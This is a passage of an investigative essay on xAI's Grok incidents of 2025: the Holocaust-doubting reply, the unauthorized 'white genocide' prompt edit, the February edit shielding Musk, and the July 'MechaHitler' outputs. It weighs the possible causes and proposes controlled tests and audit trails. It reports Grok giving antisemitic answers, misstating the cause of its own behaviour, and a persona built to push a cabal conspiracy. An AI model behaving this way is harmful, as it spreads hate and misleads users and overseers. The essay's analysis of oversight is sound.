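Neither prompt contains the idea that someone might have manipulated the Holocaust death toll, so Grok got it from somewhere else, and its training data is an obvious candidate. Models learn from text that comes largely from the internet, where Holocaust deniers have written a great deal. A model can therefore learn both the accepted figure and the standard insinuations against it, and a prompt to be skeptical might then lead it to repeat the insinuations. Patrick Hall told NPR that language models before November 2022 produced "instance after instance of antisemitic speech". NPR added that OpenAI has more recently employed large numbers of workers to remove toxic material from training data.

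Developers can also change a model's behavior through fine-tuning, which means training it further without changing the system prompt. The Decoder reported that in tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The outlet suggested that xAI might be using fine-tuning or adjusting the probabilities of certain outputs. When someone called for more openness about such methods, xAI's Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point", without confirming or denying their use. The tests are still a reason not to assume that every change in Grok's answers comes from its prompt.

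xAI's instructions to its data annotators, who label examples for training, might also matter. According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, internal documents seen by Business Insider advised annotators to mark examples of "woke ideology" and avoid "social phobias" such as racism and antisemitism. This could make a model more likely to question views it associates with the political left. But that is very different from doubting a death toll, and no one has shown a connection.

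The only direct testimony for fine-tuning in May is Grok's reply to Mediaite that a "May 2025 fine-tuning update" had given too much weight to "white genocide". This contradicts xAI's statement that someone had edited the prompt. Platformer recounted that two computer scientists who spoke to 404 Media also pointed to the prompt, because editing it is the quick and careless way to change a bot's answers. Their argument concerns the "white genocide" replies, which began and ended abruptly, whereas a single odd answer about the Holocaust could have arisen without a sudden change.

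It may not need a special cause at all. Chatbots usually choose among likely next words with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.5 percent of Grok's answers to the question about the death toll express doubt, and that users ask it 500 times. If the answers are independent, the probability of at least one doubtful answer is

1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 0.92,

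or about 92 percent. A shocking reply would almost certainly turn up even if nothing had changed that week.

The Holocaust reply became news because it was shocking, while users had no reason to share ordinary answers to the same question. Its appearance therefore shows only that at least one answer in 500 expressed doubt. If the 14 May change raised the rate of such answers tenfold, to 5 percent, at least one was virtually certain with the change and 92 percent likely without it. This favors the change by only about 1.09 to 1, whereas an answer that was picked at random and expressed doubt would favor it by ten to one.

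The result depends on the invented rate. If only 0.01 percent of answers normally expressed doubt, the probability of seeing at least one such answer in 500 would be about 5 percent, and a single reply would be good evidence that something had changed. Without the real rate, the reply's wording is more informative than the fact that the reply appeared. The wording is evidence against chance alone, because "skeptical" and "mainstream" are prominent in both sets of instructions. Chance more plausibly explains why one user got this answer and others did not.

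### A test that could separate the explanations

To find the cause, a tester would ask the same model the same question many times and change only its instructions. The question would be the one Calcalist quoted, "How many Jews did Hitler kill?" The tester would use the model version and settings of 15 May 2025 and supply the same search results each time, so that later news coverage could not affect the answers. The test would compare four versions of the prompt, and people who did not know which version had produced an answer would judge whether it cast doubt on the death toll.

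| Instructions given to the model | If the 14 May change was the cause | If the skeptical sentence was the cause | If the model was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Doubt is rare | Doubt is rare | Same rate in every row |
| Skeptical sentence only | Rare | More common | Same rate |
| 14 May edit only | More common | Rare | Same rate |
| Both | More common | More common | Same rate |

If doubt became common only in the last row, the two instructions together would have caused it. The tester would also need to include the analysis step, in case the edit was made there, and try partial versions of the edit to see whether a remnant was enough to cause the doubt.

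A few dozen questions would be too few. At the invented rates used above, 1,000 runs of each version would produce about 5 doubtful answers without the instruction at fault and about 50 with it, a difference too large to be chance. If 1,000 runs produced no doubtful answers, the true rate would probably be below 0.3 percent.

Outsiders could have tried part of this in May 2025 by running the approved prompt with and without the skeptical sentence on Grok 3, then xAI's current model. The published prompts mention a paid service through which programmers could send questions to the model. But the version on that service may have differed from the one behind the X bot, and xAI could change it at any time.

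A lasting test would need the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. In late 2025 xAI's GitHub page listed the weights of only the much older Grok-1, though a company can release weights elsewhere. Even with Grok 3's weights, outsiders would lack the real text of the 14 May edit. They could test the extracted instruction instead to learn whether such a text would make Grok doubt the death toll, but not whether anyone at xAI wrote it.

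xAI was in a much better position. It had the model, and its investigation of the edit should have given it the text. In July it followed its ablations with simulations of the posts and threads that had set off the bad answers, and it could have put the question about the Holocaust through the same procedure.

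## Rogue employee, weak controls or direction from above

xAI did not say who made the 14 May change or why, and three views of the matter have competed since. xAI's own view is that someone got around its review process, which it then tightened. Critics of that process think the culprit matters less than how easy the edit was. Others suspect Elon Musk, or employees who wanted to please him. These views overlap, because an employee hoping to please Musk could have taken advantage of weak controls.

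None of these explanations includes a motive for making Grok doubt the Holocaust death toll. If the edit contributed to the Holocaust reply, it probably did so by accident, whoever wrote it.

### An employee acting alone

xAI said that whoever edited the prompt on 14 May had bypassed code review, in which a second person checks a change before it takes effect. The best support for its account is the February 2025 edit that told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

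*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) collects the replies that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin posted on X. Babuschkin blamed an employee for "pushing a change to the prompt that they thought would help" without checking with anyone else. In a separate post, he wrote that the employee had come from OpenAI, a rival company, and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point".

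By xAI's own account, one person could change Grok's public answers without anyone else's approval. This makes the May explanation plausible, as does the clumsiness of the May edit. Managers who planned to change Grok's answers about South Africa would probably have tested the wording first, and a few questions about baseball would have exposed the problem.

The February incident does not independently support the May statement, because both explanations come from xAI and neither names the employee. The February explanation was easier to check, because users had already read the instruction.

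After the February edit, Babuschkin wrote, "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," and added that he was glad xAI kept its prompts open. But users were the ones who caught the edit, after it had affected Grok's answers. Less than three months later, someone made another unapproved edit.

### A process that one person could bypass

Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, wrote *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* as xAI posted its statement. The piece says little about who made the edit. DiResta noted that it was the second supposed "lone wolf" edit, a phrase she took from Grok. She argued that a chatbot will always reflect some of its owner's values, so the owner should at least make them visible. In her view, trust depends on people believing that nobody is quietly steering the system to suit an owner's "personal whims and political impulses".

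She made three proposals:

- Companies would publish their system prompts with a version history, so that readers could see when a company had told a model to take a position.
- They would disclose when they had manually adjusted a model's behavior after its training, for instance in response to the news, a regulator's inquiry or an executive's decision.
- They would keep audit trails for outputs. She did not spell out what these would contain, but a useful trail would link each answer to the model and instructions that produced it.

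An audit trail of that kind would have helped explain the Holocaust reply by showing whether any of the 14 May edit was still in the prompt when Grok wrote the reply the next day.

The second proposal covers a case that xAI's promises did not. The company had promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, but an edit that Musk or another executive had approved would pass that review, and readers would still not know about it. Unannounced changes are common at other companies too. Platformer pointed to OpenAI's unannounced update in April 2025, which made ChatGPT excessively flattering.

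DiResta compared xAI's response with Google's in February 2024, when the image generator in its Gemini chatbot produced Black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazi soldiers. The executive in charge paused the feature, explained the failure and apologized. Musk attacked Google at the time for "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". When DiResta wrote about Grok, Musk had not yet acknowledged its off-topic replies.

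Some engineers blame the May incident on poor release practice. MLOps Community's *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong* recommends treating a prompt like a model, which means releasing a new version gradually, measuring the results and going back to the old version if they get worse. If xAI had first tried the edited prompt on 1 percent of questions, staff would have seen answers about "white genocide" under pictures of dogs before most users did.

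Gradual release is much less likely to catch a rare failure. Take the invented figures from the previous section, in which users ask about the Holocaust death toll 500 times and the edit makes 5 percent of the answers doubtful. A 1 percent trial would include about five of those questions, and the probability of seeing even one doubtful answer would be

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23,

or 23 percent. Testers would have to ask about the Holocaust deliberately, and many times.

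### Musk, or staff who wanted to please him

Gizmodo suspected that Musk, xAI's owner, was responsible for the edit, because xAI avoided the word "employee" when describing it. But xAI used the word later in the same statement, when it promised new checks.

The rest of Gizmodo's argument is circumstantial. Musk had long promoted the idea that black South Africans are killing white farmers because of their race. On 13 May, Grok contradicted a post about white crosses that he had shared, and someone edited its prompt the next morning. People joked about Musk's late nights because the edit came at 3:15 AM in California. Gizmodo pointed out that it was 1:15 PM in Qatar and that Musk was in the Middle East with President Trump. An account that tracks his jet reported that it landed in Doha that day.

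There was also a precedent for direction from above. In 2023 President Biden's post about the Super Bowl got 29 million impressions and Musk's got 9 million. Musk flew to San Francisco to demand changes to Twitter's algorithm, after which his posts flooded users' feeds.

Motive is the strongest part of the case that Musk was responsible for the edit. The time zone shows only that he could have been awake, as many other people were. The 2023 episode shows that he was willing to have a product altered for his own benefit, but he ordered his engineers to do it and did not go around them. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* (2025) reports that when a user accused Musk of making the edit, Grok jokingly replied that he "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". The joke is worthless as testimony, but the objection is reasonable, because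 an owner can simply authorize an edit. On the other hand, if Musk had told someone to skip the review, xAI could still have called the result a violation of its policies.

Gizmodo acknowledged, "we don't have proof that Musk was involved." It suggested that some workers at xAI might instead have seen Grok fact-checking their boss and wanted to tilt its answers in his favor.

That alternative fits the February incident well. Babuschkin described an employee making a change "they thought would help", which sounds much like someone trying to please the boss, since the edit protected Musk's reputation. Shortly before, Grok had told users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Nolan reported that Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and that xAI fixed it, as any company would have. But an employee who saw this could have concluded that other unflattering answers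 about Musk were also faults to correct.

Both edits moved Grok toward Musk's side. The one in May apparently endorsed a claim he had been promoting. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially because the public probably hears only about edits that cause a scandal.

Musk later influenced Grok's politics openly. In mid-2025 Grok said that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and vowed to change it, NPR reported. xAI's update that July told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". This makes direction from above more believable in general, but it also suggests that Musk had little need to hide such direction.

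Grok can agree with Musk without being told to. After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users found that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. Willison thought the model had probably inferred from its ownership that Musk's views were relevant, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. Agreement with Musk is therefore poor evidence that someone instructed Grok, although xAI confirmed in May that someone had.

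### Records that could identify the author

xAI said it had carried out a thorough investigation, so it presumably examined at least some of the records that would distinguish these views. Software companies normally keep an edit history, which records the text of each change, the account that made it, the time and any approval. Access logs record who signed in to a system and when.

| Record | If an employee acted alone | If the controls were weak | If the direction came from above |
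|---|---|---|---|
| Edit history | One account made the edit and nobody approved it | The system accepted the edit without approval | A manager approved the edit, or Musk's account made it |
| Access logs | The author used special access or a colleague's account | Many people could change the live prompt by themselves | Musk or an aide signed in shortly before 3:15 AM |
| Messages from 13 and 14 May | No one discussed the edit beforehand | Staff had warned that review was easy to skip | Musk or a manager asked for a change |

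The edit history alone could not establish whether an employee had acted independently or on a spoken order from Musk, because it would show the same user account in both cases. If xAI named whoever made the edit, reporters could ask that person directly, though he or she would have reasons to blame someone else. The company's treatment of the employee would be weaker evidence, since even a dismissal would fit both a culprit and a scapegoat.

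The same history would help explain the Holocaust reply, because it would contain the actual wording of the edit and when xAI removed it. xAI could publish both without naming anyone.

### The July 2025 failure

Within two months, xAI faced a worse incident. Over the weekend of 4 July, it instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if the bot could substantiate them. By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", NPR reported. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with Jewish people, it answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." xAI removed the new instruction that day.

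Publishing Grok's prompts at first seemed to have worked. xAI had made the change in Grok's public instructions, as PolitiFact noted, so outsiders could read it. On 10 July Willison quoted the "politically incorrect" line and the one about media bias as his best guess at the cause. The post is collected in his *13 posts tagged “xai”*.

xAI's post-mortem then blamed different lines, from the retired instructions that an update had accidentally added at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, according to the copy on *groks instructies*. At least one of those lines was missing from the published prompts, as Willison found. If xAI's explanation is right, its public files had pointed readers to the wrong lines.

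Willison also passed on an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that an edited prompt could be the whole explanation. Bicking argued that a similar edit would not push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI must have been looser about safety in the model itself. He offered no test of this, but the point also applies to May, because a well-trained model should give the Holocaust death toll without doubting it even when its prompt tells it to be skeptical.

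The post-mortem was far more informative than xAI's statement in May:

| | February 2025 | 14 May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | Users found it | Not published | Published by xAI |
| Who was responsible | An unnamed former OpenAI employee | Not stated | No individual blamed |
| How it got through | The employee asked no one | Review bypassed, method not stated | A software update added it by accident |
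| When it ended | "Immediately" after users pointed it out | Not stated | xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 PM on 8 July |
| Tests of the cause | None reported | None reported | Repeated trials with altered instructions |

The July incident also strengthens the criticism of xAI's controls. The company blamed a faulty update rather than a rogue employee, so a rule against unauthorized edits would not have prevented it. xAI said it routinely tests changes to the bot before release, yet the retired instructions went live.

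### xAI's promises after sixteen months

In May 2025 xAI promised extra checks on employees, a monitoring team and public prompts. Platformer doubted from the start that xAI would follow through, and noted that the company had just missed its own deadline for a final AI safety framework.

The checks are the hardest promise to assess because xAI did not describe them. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, an article in The Batch, listed them as "unspecified". The July incident does not show that the checks failed, because according to xAI nobody had made an unauthorized edit.

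The monitoring team was supposed to be on duty around the clock, but the July post-mortem does not mention such a team. It says that "technical staff" monitor the bot and that feedback from X users helps significantly. The timing also casts doubt on the monitoring. The faulty update went live at 11 PM, xAI noticed bad replies the next morning, and it switched the bot off in mid-afternoon, about 16 hours after the update. Staff may have been watching overnight if the worst replies came later, but they did not stop the bot quickly once they had seen the problem. xAI said it had since added "observability systems", meaning tools for tracking what its software does, but gave no details.

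xAI did publish its prompts, and for several months it kept updating them. In July 2025 it changed Grok 4's instructions to stop it from looking up Musk's opinions, and Willison (2025) was able to link to the exact edit on GitHub. That November the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts, including the one for the X bot. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found no such openness about leading models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or three Chinese developers. Only Anthropic, which had published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, was comparable.

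Even then the files were incomplete. Willison complained in July 2025 that xAI updated them by hand, which was "clearly not adequate for the job", and suggested publishing each new prompt automatically. Later that year 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was revealing the instructions for characters users could talk to. One character's instructions were to convince people that a secret global cabal controls the world. The institute's November list of what xAI had published does not include these personas.

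Prompts are also only one way to control a chatbot, as Babuschkin conceded when he said "Good point". Even after xAI removed the February instruction, Grok became more cautious about climate change and Trump's approach to democracy, according to The Decoder. DiResta's proposal to disclose adjustments made after training would cover this gap.

The updates then appear to have stopped. SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026, and the company's GitHub page is now called SpaceXAI. A version of the page that lists activity up to 10 September 2026 gives 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to the Grok prompts. In the meantime, the company had released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 and was still updating other projects on the page, including the algorithm behind X's feed. The bot's instructions may have stayed the same in those ten months, but xAI had edited them repeatedly in 2025.

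xAI had also invited the public to comment on the prompts. The page shows 66 open issues, which are questions or complaints from users, and 27 open proposals for edits. An xAI page from October 2025 showed 46 and 25.

By April 2026 Willison was calling Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes its chat products' system prompts, in a post collected in his *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. He did not explain why he left out xAI, whose old files were still online.

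DiResta had warned that publishing the prompts might be "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon". Publication continued for at least six months, through the July scandal, and no public evidence links the end of the updates to an embarrassment.

The company has since published another prompt, again under pressure. In July 2026 users discovered that Grok Build, its tool for programmers, could upload an entire folder from their computers, including passwords and private documents. Within about a day the company released the tool's code, which included the system prompt. Willison found that the company had published the code in a single upload with no earlier versions, so readers could see the current instructions but not how they had changed.
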